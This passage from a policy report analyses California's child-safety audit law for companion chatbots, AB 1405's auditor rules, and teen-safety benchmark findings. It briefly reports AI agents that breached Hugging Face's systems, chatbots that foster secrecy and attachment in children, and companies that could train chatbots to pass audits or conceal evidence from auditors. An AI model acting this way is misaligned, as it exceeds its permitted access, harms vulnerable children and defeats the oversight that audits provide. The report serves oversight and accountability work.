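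Three AI models graded the answers, and the researchers checked these grades against those of a panel of 30 parents and a clinical psychologist. When a second parent graded the same answers, the two parents agreed 78% of the time. The AI grades matched the parents' about as well as the parents matched each other, which is reassuring about the method. But the parents' disagreement shows that what counts as "acceptable" is partly a matter of opinion, so an assessment that reports a 4% failure rate should explain who decided what counted as a failure.

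KORA tested finished apps rather than models on their own. An AI playing a child of 10 to 12 or 13 to 17 held 104 conversations with each of 11 apps, four for each of 26 risks. All the apps were on their default settings. An AI judge rated 47% of the 1,144 conversations as failures. In one, the AI played a lonely 10-year-old girl, and the app told her that it would choose her every day and keep her secret. The apps' filters, policies and parental controls looked better than their conversations, so an operator that assessed only those features would probably underestimate the risk.

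Four conversations per risk are enough to find problems across a market but too few to show that any one app is safe. If an app passed all four conversations about attachment, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 50%. An operator would need to run the same scenarios hundreds of times on its own product.

Some findings suggest that what makes a companion appealing also makes it risky. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models on material for three age groups from birth to 18 and found that more interactive models tended to be less age-appropriate (a correlation of −0.48). In KORA's study of apps, resistance to flattery predicted safety better than any other behavior.

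None of this measures dependence itself, which takes time to develop. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers, describes how emotional support can turn into attachment and dependence, which can disrupt users' wellbeing, social lives, morality and schoolwork.

A ten-minute test cannot follow such a process. Dependence also counts only if it leads to severe and foreseeable psychological harm or to one of the other three kinds of covered harm.

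Even within one sitting, chatbots can perform worse as the conversation gets longer. Klein's *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025) reports that researchers from Stanford and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, spent four months testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* says that in longer conversations the chatbots missed warning signs and their safeguards weakened. Arif and colleagues also simulated 100 conversations in which a child keeps asking follow-up questions, and the quality of the answers dropped by up to 0.96 points on their five-point scale.

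An hour is a natural length for a test conversation, because under Adam's Law a child's session stops after an hour unless a parent changes the setting. Repeated visits over several months are much harder to simulate. apgard ai's *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing* announces a benchmark that will follow how conversations develop. For now, a company's own usage records are probably the best evidence about dependence.

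### Privacy and discrimination

Ten of the 11 apps in KORA's study accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without cautioning the child. That is a warning sign, but a covered harm requires a "highly offensive" intrusion on a legal privacy right, and whether one occurs depends largely on what the company does with the address. Outsiders can't learn that by chatting with the app, but the company can trace where the data goes and who has access to it, so this part of an assessment should rely on more than chat tests.

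Discrimination has the least evidence. Benchmarks such as KORA's check whether a chatbot repeats stereotypes, not whether it treats a child worse because of a protected trait. To test for that, a company could send the same request for help from pairs of simulated children who differ only in race or disability and compare the answers. None of the tests above focuses on such a comparison. The closest result comes from Arif and colleagues, who translated their 500 questions and found significantly lower scores in Urdu than in English, Mandarin or Hindi. A court would have to decide whether weaker protection for Urdu-speaking children was unlawful.

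The table shows which covered harms the main tests address.

| Test | Sample | Physical harm | Emotional harm | Privacy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 1,200 answers from one model | Yes | Little | No | No |
| Brewster and colleagues | 75 conversations with 25 chatbots | Yes | Little | No | No |
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | 500 prompts, seven models | Partly | Yes | Only misuse by others | No |
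| Arif and colleagues | 500 questions and 100 longer scenarios, 13 models | Yes | Partly | Yes | Bias only |
| KORA | 1,144 conversations with 11 apps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bias only |

Every test in the table uses simulated children, so none can measure how many real children are harmed. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey that comes closer. Of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure depends on what the teenagers remembered and what each of them counted as encouragement. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that followed young users over time to see whether chatbots changed their risk of suicide.

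### A worked example

Marlow is a hypothetical chatbot open to users aged 13 and over. Its operator has $2 billion in annual revenue, had its first audit in November 2028 and wants to switch Marlow to a new language model in May 2029. All figures in this example are invented. The self-harm part of the assessment might look like this.

The company cites CAREBench and KORA as the public benchmarks it consulted. Because both rely on single prompts or short conversations, it also writes its own tests with two adolescent psychologists, whom it names. An AI plays a teenager in three situations, 300 times each. In the first, the teenager states suicidal thoughts directly. In the second, the teenager hints at them over 60 messages, roughly an hour of chat. In the third, the teenager asks about methods of self-harm "for a presentation". Marlow fails if it supplies a method, discourages the teenager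 from telling an adult or never offers a crisis referral. An AI judge grades every conversation. The psychologists regrade 270 of them without knowing which version they are reading, and agree with the judge on 240.

| Situation (300 conversations each) | Failures, current version | Failures, new model before fixes | Failures, new model after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) | 3 (1%) |
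| Scattered hints | 36 (12%) | 57 (19%) | 30 (10%) |
| "For a presentation" | 15 (5%) | 18 (6%) | 6 (2%) |

The new model is clearly worse at noticing scattered hints. If the two versions were equally good, a gap as large as 36 to 57 would occur by chance only about one time in 50. The company finds that its safety filter reads only the latest message, so it adds a filter that rereads the whole session. It also instructs Marlow to withhold methods whatever the stated purpose, and assigns an employee to call every crisis number once a month.

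In 300 conversations about ordinary sadness, such as a breakup or a failed exam, Marlow offered a crisis line 15 times before the new filter and 42 times with it. Too many referrals could teach teenagers to ignore them. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. None of these adults reported calling the crisis line that the chatbot suggested, and some found the referral distressing. The company accepts the extra referrals, records its reasons and plans to review them after three months.

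The statute does not require it, but the company also estimates how often the situation arises, to judge whether a 10% failure rate is tolerable. Marlow has 200,000 sessions a week with Californian teenagers, and about one in 500 contains scattered hints of suicidal thoughts. Marlow would mishandle about 40 of these 400 weekly sessions, compared with 48 now and 76 if the company had released the new model without fixes.

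Whether Marlow needs an extra audit before May depends on whether risk is assessed before or after mitigation. After mitigation, the finished version does no worse than the current one, so the company could report no increase. The order of the statutory steps suggests that the assessment comes before mitigation. If so, the relevant rise is from 12% to 19% and the audit is due, so a cautious company would pay for it.

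The company could also have avoided the question by running a smaller test. With 100 conversations per version, the same rates would have produced 12 and 19 failures. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six, so the company could have truthfully written that its tests showed no clear increase in risk.

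## What a child safety audit must examine

An operator designs and runs its own safety tests and interprets the results. The child safety audit is the first time the law requires an outsider to review that work. The final text on GovBuddy requires the auditor to report "whether the operator has established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with Adam's Law.

The act contains two versions of the audit section. The second applies because AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, also became law. The official digest at the top of the act mentions a lead auditor who certifies the results under penalty of perjury, but only the first version, which does not apply, requires that certification.

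### The five parts of the audit report

The auditor's report must contain:

1. A description of the policies and practices that are meant to keep the operator in compliance with each requirement of the law.
2. A description of the measures the operator took against risks of covered harm, with documentation of the tests of whether those measures work.
3. Descriptions of the internal controls, policies and practices behind the protections for children, such as the crisis protocol and time limits, and behind the limits on advertising and data use.
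4. A description of any material deviations from the law, with an explanation.
5. A detailed assessment of the operator's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge of them and given those people real authority.

The audit must cover "each requirement", including those that rarely come up. For example, if an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The auditor must describe the company's policy for such a case even if none has occurred.

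The second part of the report puts pressure on operators to test their fixes. The risk assessment rules require an operator to reduce risks and document how, but they do not expressly require it to check that the fixes worked. An operator that skipped testing will have no results to show the auditor. It could still argue that it has complied, because the report only has to document testing "that was performed".

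Documents are better evidence than chats of whether an operator follows the advertising and data rules. If a child mentions wanting new running shoes, the operator may advertise shoes in that session but may not add the interest to a profile of the child. A record of what the advertising system stores would show whether the operator added it.

The law does not define a "material" deviation. If an operator failed to alert three parents out of several thousand, an auditor who judges materiality by percentage might leave the failures out, even though each involved a child in immediate danger. The law also does not specify whether the operator or the auditor should provide the explanation.

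Only the fifth part requires an "assessment"; the others require descriptions. It is also the auditor's best opportunity to determine whether a safety program works in practice or exists only in written policies. The auditor must examine the "designation and empowerment" of senior personnel, so it is not enough for a company to name someone. An auditor could ask whether the responsible manager has ever delayed a release and what happened next. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about safety. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they wanted companies to name the executives responsible for safety, tie their performance reviews to safety results, and keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. Adam's Law requires none of these measures, but an auditor could reasonably look for them as signs of real authority.

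AB 1405 adds to what the report must contain. As worded in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it requires a registered auditor to state the audit's scope, supply the evidence for its results and, where appropriate, suggest remedies for each deficiency. The auditor must also disclose the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the evidence or access. But these rules bind only registered auditors, and the state does not have to open the registry until January 1, 2029, the day the first audits are due. An auditor who finishes in November 2028 may well be unregistered, and neither law would then expressly require the report to explain the auditor's methods or disclose what the auditor could not examine.

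### An audit of controls, with no pass mark

Adam's Law sets no maximum failure rate for chatbots and does not require the auditor to give an overall grade. Even if the report describes serious failures, the audit section does not bar the company from offering the chatbot or expressly require it to fix the failures. A prosecutor could still sue if the facts in the report amounted to a breach of another duty.

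There is a good case for auditing controls because a chatbot may change many times in the two years between audits, and a test result can soon be out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine the whole company for this reason. They warn of "configuration drift", in which a company changes a filter, an instruction or a memory setting after the audit and the product no longer matches what the auditor examined. They also warn that an auditor can give a favorable report on a company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. Reliable testing of every update before release is better evidence about next year's chatbot than a good test score today.

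A controls audit can miss an unsafe chatbot if the operator's paperwork is good. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that for an audit to be informative, auditors must at least be able to put questions to the system, because its answers are direct evidence of how it behaves. By that standard, auditing documents alone is not enough.

Adam's Law does not forbid an auditor from testing the chatbot, but it gives the auditor a right of access only to "documentation". If the chatbot is already on the market, the auditor can open an ordinary account. To run thousands of automated conversations or test a version with its filters switched off, the auditor would probably need the company's agreement. Access is most limited in an audit before launch, because there is no public product to try and the law does not guarantee access to an unreleased one.

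### The same duty under two kinds of audit

A single duty illustrates the difference. Operators must take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm, and must have a crisis protocol for children in danger. Marlow, the hypothetical chatbot from the risk assessment example, is due for its next regular audit by November 2030. The figures below are again invented.

An auditor working only from documents might request:

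- The crisis protocol and Marlow's rules on self-harm, with every change since the last audit.
- A list of all updates, the risk assessments, and the test conversations behind them.
- The log of conversations that Marlow's system flagged as an imminent threat, with the action taken in each.
- Complaints from the public about self-harm.
- The job description of the manager responsible for the protocol, and minutes of meetings at which the manager objected to a release.

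Marlow has had 14 updates since the last audit. The company treated five as substantial modifications and completed the required assessment for each before release. The auditor checks all 14 and finds that in one of the other nine, an engineer deleted a sentence on how the model should respond to teenagers, and nobody tested the effect. The auditor records a possible deviation because the deletion may have been a substantial modification.

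The log contains 1,200 flagged conversations, and the auditor picks 60 at random. In 57 of them, the company either notified a parent or gave the child a direct route to a crisis line, as the law requires. In the other three, it did neither. The failure rate across the whole log is therefore probably between 1% and 14%. The auditor concludes that the company has a suitable protocol and usually follows it, and describes the three failures and the untested deletion.

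This audit can't find conversations that Marlow's system missed, because the log contains only those it flagged. If a teenager hinted at suicide for an hour and the system missed it, the log would have no entry to sample. Reading a random sample of ordinary sessions would hardly help, because only about one session in 500 contains such hints. A sample of 60 would contain none almost nine times out of ten.

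An auditor who also tests the chatbot can create the rare situation. The auditor opens accounts with an age signal for 13-to-15-year-olds, without telling the company which ones they are, and runs 300 simulated conversations with scattered hints. Marlow fails 48 of them (16%), compared with 30 of 300 (10%) in the company's own assessment. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in 100. With the company's help, the auditor then restores the deleted sentence on a test copy, and the failure rate drops back to about 10%.

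The second auditor can report roughly how much worse the live product is than the documents suggest. The auditor still needed the documents, because without the list of updates they would have had little idea where to look for the cause. Neither auditor can tell from the law whether a 16% failure rate means that the company's measures were unreasonable.

### What testing can find

Recent research gives examples of safety measures that look convincing but only partly work. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. Twelve clinicians helped design the study, and an AI model judged each conversation against up to 22 safety criteria. The study ran the scenarios with and without an instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence.

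The instruction cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and the rate for emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. But it did almost nothing for two risks that matter more. The chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, and the failure rate for self-harm stayed close to 75%. An auditor who read that a company had given its chatbot such an instruction might reasonably, but wrongly, count it as a measure against all these risks.

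Mock and colleagues also varied how the simulated teenager reacted within the same conversation. Without the instruction, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a refusal. An auditor's test should therefore include a simulated teenager who argues. A failure in this study could be a missed warning sign or a late response, so the figures do not measure how often chatbots encourage self-harm. The researchers also tested the models through developer interfaces, without the filters and settings that a finished app may add.

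*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a better model for testing finished products. Researchers from Singapore's media regulator and FAR.AI, an AI safety group, held 960 conversations of 20 turns each through the chatbots' public interfaces. They simulated six people, from teenagers to an elderly person, at two stages of a suicidal crisis. The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, averaged 15.1 harmful behaviors per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general assistants. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) analyzed 1,674 simulated dialogues with Replika and found that the app often mirrored or normalized talk of self-harm instead of redirecting it.

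The Singapore study also shows how much an auditor's conclusion can depend on the measure. Nearly half the conversations with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 contained at least one harmful behavior, but the models averaged only 2.1 and 1.4 such behaviors per conversation, and Liao and colleagues placed both in the safest group. Adam's Law sets no pass mark, so auditors who test a chatbot should explain which measure they chose and why.

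### What the auditor may see

The auditor has a right to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the work. Given what the report must contain, this should cover raw test results, release records, complaints and minutes of safety meetings. The law does not mention source code, the model itself or interviews with staff, though it is hard to judge a manager's real authority without interviewing the manager and a few colleagues. It also does not specify who settles disputes about what is reasonably necessary.

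The operator may impose security rules to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, cybersecurity, privacy or public safety. It may restrict note-taking, forbid the auditor to copy or remove anything, and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. This could conflict with AB 1405, which requires registered auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years. Neither law specifies which rule prevails, so auditors would be wise to settle this in the contract before starting work.

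*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a recent case in which outside investigators had limited access. After autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers conducted the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. An operator under Adam's Law could also deny the auditor access to the model and insist on on-site work, but it could not limit the audit to a few chosen questions, because the law fixes the five parts of the report.

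Operators have real reasons to want limits. While the bill was pending, TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that audits force companies to disclose sensitive technical information to outsiders and do not necessarily make products safer than strong internal testing does. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the audits burdensome and ineffective. Even query access to a model carries some risk, since people have used it to extract training data and build cheaper copies of the model.

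Privacy is the best argument for limiting what a child safety auditor can see, because the most useful evidence includes children's conversations about suicide, abuse and sex. The law's data rules probably do not prevent an auditor from reading these conversations, since operators may share a child's personal information when necessary to comply with state law. But an operator could reasonably remove names and require the auditor to read the transcripts on site.

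Most of these concerns are good reasons for precautions but much weaker reasons to withhold the evidence altogether. Casper, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that financial auditors and nuclear inspectors already handle secrets under confidentiality rules or on site. A company can also keep the model on its own servers and let auditors test it there. Brundage and colleagues add that a secure testing setup should stop the company from watching the auditor's tests, because the company could otherwise train its chatbot to pass them.

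They also recommend that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditing standards allow. Adam's Law has no such rule, but AB 1405 at least requires a registered auditor to report a material gap in access.

Anthropic, a large AI developer, has proposed giving independent evaluators more access than Adam's Law gives auditors. Its 2026 policy proposal, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would give evaluators unredacted risk reports, access to a developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to their questions. They could not copy or disclose confidential information but would otherwise be mostly free to publish. The proposal concerns catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so Anthropic might not support the same access for child safety audits.

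### How much access an audit needs

In 2024, most outside auditors of leading AI systems could query a model but saw little of the company's internal information. Casper and colleagues called this "black-box" access and compared it with "white-box" access, which lets an auditor inspect and modify the model's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and internal test results. They found that black-box testing can reveal a failure but often not its cause, and that internal documents help auditors choose better tests. Adam's Law guarantees auditors only documents, which give them context that earlier auditors lacked but don't let them test the model.

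Brundage and colleagues defined four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Access | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, some internal documents, key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
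| 2. Moderate | Months | Some model internals, test logs, decision records, interviews across teams | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | Full access to models, staff and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

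A child safety audit does not fit neatly into any row. An audit based only on documents lacks even the testing expected at the lowest level. But an auditor who must determine whether a company "adhered to" its policies has to detect gaps between documents and practice, which requires a second-level audit. At $1 million every two years, such an audit would cost an operator with $500 million in annual revenue about 0.1% of revenue. The cost may be lower, because the estimates are for audits that cover many more risks.

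Whether more access is the best way to improve an audit depends on what the audit is testing. Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors with different amounts of model access, data (the number of queries) and computing power. Data and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. The resources could partly substitute for each other, so a company that refuses to open up its model could offer an auditor more queries instead.

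These experiments used small models for the first two tasks and did not test child safety, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that an auditor looking for discrimination between children should ask for many test conversations before asking for the model's internals. An auditor who suspects a company has doctored its test results would need a closer look at the system.

Existing professional standards may not fill the gaps in the law. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a voluntary standard for outside evaluators that covers access to AI systems, data and documents. The standard does not require access to the development process, the code or the people who built the system. An auditor who followed it could test the chatbot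 but might not get to interview the manager responsible for child safety.

### Keeping documents and reusing other audits

The operator must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report and the documentation behind it for as long as the chatbot is deployed, plus five years. If a company withdraws a chatbot in June 2033, it must keep both until June 2038. This lets a later auditor check whether the company fixed an old problem, and it preserves evidence for a prosecutor.

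The retention period is less clear for a service that changes constantly but never closes, so keeping the files is safer. If each major version is a separate chatbot, the company could discard a version's files five years after replacing it. If the whole service is one chatbot, the company must keep everything until five years after the service ends, which could be decades away.

An operator may also use an audit performed to comply with another law, if the scope is "substantially similar". Similar report requirements may not be enough. Reports under Illinois's SB 315 must include material deviations and a detailed assessment of internal controls and of the authority of senior staff, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Adam's Law lists its required contents in nearly the same words. But the Illinois audits concern catastrophic risks from the most advanced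 models, so an auditor could examine a company's defenses against cyberattacks without checking whether its chatbot sends push notifications to 14-year-olds.

OpenAI could probably hire one auditor for both laws, who would examine shared matters, such as how the company approves releases, only once. The auditor would still need to examine the protections for children separately. The reuse rule will matter more if another state or country requires audits of chatbots that children use.

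## Who may carry out an audit

From January 1, 2029, only auditors on a state registry may conduct child safety audits. Almost anyone will be able to join the registry, because California sets no exam or minimum qualifications. These rules come from AB 1405, a separate law by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, the day before he signed Adam's Law. AB 1405 also limits which companies a registered auditor may take on and specifies what the auditor's reports must contain. The first child safety audits are due on the day registration becomes compulsory, so most of AB 1405's rules will probably not apply to them.

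### The two versions of section 21814

Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, Section 21814. The legislature gave final approval to AB 1405 on August 30 and to Adam's Law a day later, without knowing whether the governor would sign both, so it wrote a version for each outcome. In the final text on GovBuddy, the first version sets its own rules for auditors and operates only if AB 1405 fails to become law. The second operates only if AB 1405 "is chaptered and takes effect on or before January 1, 2027", and it leaves the rules for auditors to AB 1405.

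The secretary of state chaptered AB 1405, meaning filed it as law, on September 9. AB 1405 also meets the other half of the condition, because ordinary statutes signed in 2026 take effect on January 1, 2027, and AB 1405 sets no later date. Its main duties begin only in 2029, but a California statute can take effect long before its duties start. The second version therefore operates.

Only the first version requires certification under penalty of perjury, though the Legislative Counsel's digest still describes it. Under AB 1405, a registered auditor instead signs and dates a statement that the audit followed that bill's rules. An auditor that makes a false statement could lose its registration, whereas perjury is a felony.

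### Registration

AB 1405 defines a "covered AI audit" as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Adam's Law defines a child safety audit in nearly the same words, so every child safety audit is a covered AI audit.

The definition also includes audits that no law requires. Earlier versions of AB 1405 covered only audits that a state statute required. Under the final text on CalMatters, a startup that is too small to need an audit before 2032 must still use a registered auditor if it chooses to have one in 2030. Outside tests such as KORA's probably don't count as covered audits, because the testers examine a chatbot's answers and not the company's controls.

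To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and gives the Government Operations Agency (GovOps):

- its business name and contact details;
- a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations;
- a description of itself and its services in at most 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable.

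GovOps publishes this information along with a registration number, which the auditor must display in its advertising. The auditor may redact trade secrets from its procedure. It must report any change that makes the published information materially wrong within 90 days.

GovOps must also publish a prominent statement that registration is not an endorsement. The warning is justified because the law does not tell GovOps to check the quality of an auditor's procedure before listing the auditor. An operator can still compare the procedures of several auditors before hiring one. GovOps may also adopt further professional standards on independence and competence, which could make the registry more selective.

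### Independence and competence

A registered auditor must decline an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie to the company that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie. An auditor that owns a large stake in the company clearly must decline. The rule is less clear if the company pays the auditor $300,000 for the audit and $20 million a year for unrelated consulting, and AB 1405 sets no limit on income from such other work.

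Auditors may not evaluate their own work, which includes any control or assessment that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company. A consultancy that wrote the crisis protocol for Marlow, the hypothetical chatbot from the earlier examples, could not realistically audit Marlow, because every child safety audit has to cover the crisis protocol. This rule will matter a lot to specialist AI audit firms, because many of them also sell advice.

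Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while working on its audit. An audit firm also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for, or a material part in, the subject of the audit. Marlow's former head of safety testing would have to wait a year before joining an audit of Marlow, but a former payroll clerk would not.

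Auditors face no waiting period before taking a job with a company they have audited. A lead auditor could finish Marlow's audit on a Friday and start working for its operator on Monday, as long as the two had not discussed the job before the audit ended. The 2025 versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking such jobs for 12 months. The Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), described that rule as a way to prevent collusion, but senators removed it on August 25, 2026. An auditor who hopes to work for OpenAI one day has a reason to audit it leniently, even without a job offer. But a one-year ban would make auditing a less attractive career, and the field is already short of people.

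The same amendments removed an express ban on knowingly making material misrepresentations in an audit report, as well as detailed limits on disclosing a client's confidential information. Other provisions reduce the effect of both changes, since an auditor who lied would still breach the duty to report findings impartially, and Adam's Law lets an operator impose its own confidentiality requirements.

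AB 1405 requires the people on an audit to "collectively possess" the knowledge and skills the work needs, including any specialized expertise. A team that could read server logs but knew nothing about depression in teenagers would have trouble meeting this standard. The auditor initially decides whether its own team meets the standard, and GovOps is likely to review that decision only if somebody complains.

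### The rules that fell away

The table compares the rules in the first version of section 21814, which will never operate, with those that AB 1405 applies to registered auditors other than licensed accountants.

| Subject | First version of section 21814 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay that depends on the result | Express ban | No express ban |
| Financial ties | None in either direction, apart from the fee | None likely to impair independence |
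| Auditing one's own work | No express rule | Ban |
| Former employees of the operator | No express rule | 12-month wait if they worked on the subject of the audit |
| Skills | "Demonstrated competence" | The team must have the necessary skills between them |
| Names of the audit staff and their conflicts of interest | In the report | Not required |
| Remedies for deficiencies, and the audit's limitations | Not required | In the report |
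| Signature | Certifies the results under penalty of perjury | States that the audit followed AB 1405 |
| Duties of the operator | Must not compromise the auditor's independence | None |

AB 1405 is stricter on several points, but it notably lacks a ban on pay that depends on the audit's result. Suppose Marlow's operator offers its auditor $1 million plus a $200,000 bonus if the report describes no material deviations. The first version would have plainly forbidden the bonus. Under AB 1405, the bonus is probably still illegal, because it gives the auditor a financial interest in a clean report and goes beyond "reasonable compensation". The auditor's lawyer could argue that the legislature would have banned such payments explicitly if it had meant to, as it did in the first version and in SB 813, another auditing law it passed that week. GovOps could settle the matter with a short regulation.

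The operator chooses its auditor, pays it, and can pick another one two years later. An auditor that wants to be hired again therefore has a reason to avoid upsetting the operator, even if its fee is fixed, and neither set of rules removes that incentive.

The first version also placed duties on the operator. Under it, an operator that pressured its auditor would itself have broken Adam's Law, and a prosecutor could have sued. AB 1405's independence rules bind only the auditor, so a prosecutor who wanted to pursue the operator would have to argue that an audit by a compromised auditor is not "independent", and that the operator therefore has not had the required audit. That argument seems sound to me only in clear cases, such as a secret payment.

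### Licensed accountants

California-licensed certified public accountants and accounting firms must also register, but they may follow their profession's rules instead of AB 1405's lists on independence and report contents. Those rules are the state's Accountancy Act and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' ethics code and standards for attestation, in which an accountant examines and reports on something that another party is responsible for. The accountant's report must still address the subject matter that AB 1405 requires.

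Senators added this route in August 2026. A year earlier, the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses the state's accountants, had objected that AB 1405 would probably create overlapping oversight and inconsistencies in who performs audits and how (quoted in Senate Committee on Appropriations, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). The final law reduces the overlap by largely leaving it to the board to discipline accountants. If GovOps finds that an accountant has violated AB 1405, it must notify the board, which investigates and reports back.

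The separate route makes it easier for accounting firms to enter the market, and accountants who do poor work risk losing their licenses. But attestation standards require suitable criteria for evaluating a client, and the only criterion in Adam's Law is often the word "reasonable". For the duty on flattery, for example, the accountant and the operator would first have to agree on which measures are reasonable.

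### Complaints and removal from the registry

Anyone may report a registered auditor's misconduct through the GovOps website, and the agency may then investigate. It must keep each report for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus ten years, which is also how long auditors must keep the evidence behind their results. A violation is grounds for removal from the registry and for referral to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, GovOps must give it written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

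Under AB 1405, an auditor may not stop its employees from reporting its violations to GovOps, the attorney general or the labor commissioner, or retaliate against those who do. The Senate Judiciary Committee reports that a coalition including TechNet called these protections unnecessary because the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act and California's Labor Code already protect whistleblowers. AB 1405's protections cover only the auditor's own employees. An employee of the operator who knows that the company hid test results from its auditor must rely on the older laws.

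AB 1405 sets no fines and specifies no penalty for conducting audits without registering. Its main sanction is the loss of the right to conduct audits. That could close a small firm that does nothing else, but a large firm with many other clients would lose little of its income.

### Audits that finish in 2028

Nearly all first audits of chatbots already on the market will finish in 2028, before auditors have to be registered, because the ban on unregistered auditing begins only on the day of the first audit deadline. AB 1405's duties apply to "a registered AI auditor", so on a plain reading, its rules on independence, competence, reports and records do not bind an unregistered auditor who finishes in 2028. GovOps could open the registry early but is not required to.

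For these audits, Adam's Law still requires an "independent third-party auditor" and a report with the five parts described earlier, but it does not define "independent". Suppose that in August 2028 Marlow's head of child safety leaves to start a consultancy, and the operator hires that consultancy for the audit due by January. A registered auditor could not assign the former head of safety to the job, because fewer than 12 months would have passed since they left. In 2028, the only obstacle is the requirement that the auditor be "independent". A prosecutor would have a good argument that the consultancy does not qualify, citing AB 1405's list as evidence of what the legislature meant by independence, but the operator could dispute it.

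The gap looks like an accident of late amendments. Until August 25, 2026, AB 1405 would have required auditors to enroll from January 1, 2027, well before the first child safety audits. Senators then delayed that date by two years. Legislators amended Adam's Law three days later but left the gap open. The rules in the first version of section 21814 would have applied from the first audit, so the first audits would have had stricter auditor rules if AB 1405 had failed.

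Section 11549.86 of AB 1405 complicates this reading. It provides that nothing in the bill may "impede, delay, or otherwise affect the conduct" of an audit required by another law that becomes operative before AB 1405's "effective dates". The plural is puzzling because a statute normally has one effective date. If the phrase includes January 1, 2029, when registration becomes mandatory, the section supports the view that audits can go ahead in 2028 without registered auditors.

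Taken literally, however, that interpretation would exempt every child safety audit from AB 1405, including those in 2031 and 2041, because the audit section of Adam's Law becomes operative before 2029. A court would be unlikely to accept this, because the legislature chose the second version of section 21814 for the case in which AB 1405 regulates the auditors. If "effective dates" instead means January 1, 2027, the clause does not affect Adam's Law, because the audit section becomes operative on that date rather than before it. The gap remains in that case too, because the duties still apply only to registered auditors. These are interpretations of the wording, since AB 1405 is not yet in force and no court has ruled on it.

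An operator can close the gap for its own audit by writing AB 1405's rules into its 2028 contract and hiring a firm that intends to register. If an operator wants to launch a new chatbot on January 15, 2029, and any of the audit work falls in that month, the auditor must be registered by then, even though the registry may be only two weeks old.

### Independent verification organizations

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, became law on the same day as AB 1405. It creates a second status for auditors, the independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO is an AI auditor that GovOps has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must publish its designation criteria by January 1, 2028. In the final text on GovBuddy, the criteria include enough technical staff, the ability to manage conflicts of interest, and independence from the companies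 under assessment. An IVO may charge market rates but may not accept pay that depends on its findings. It must report each year to GovOps and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its relevant funding.

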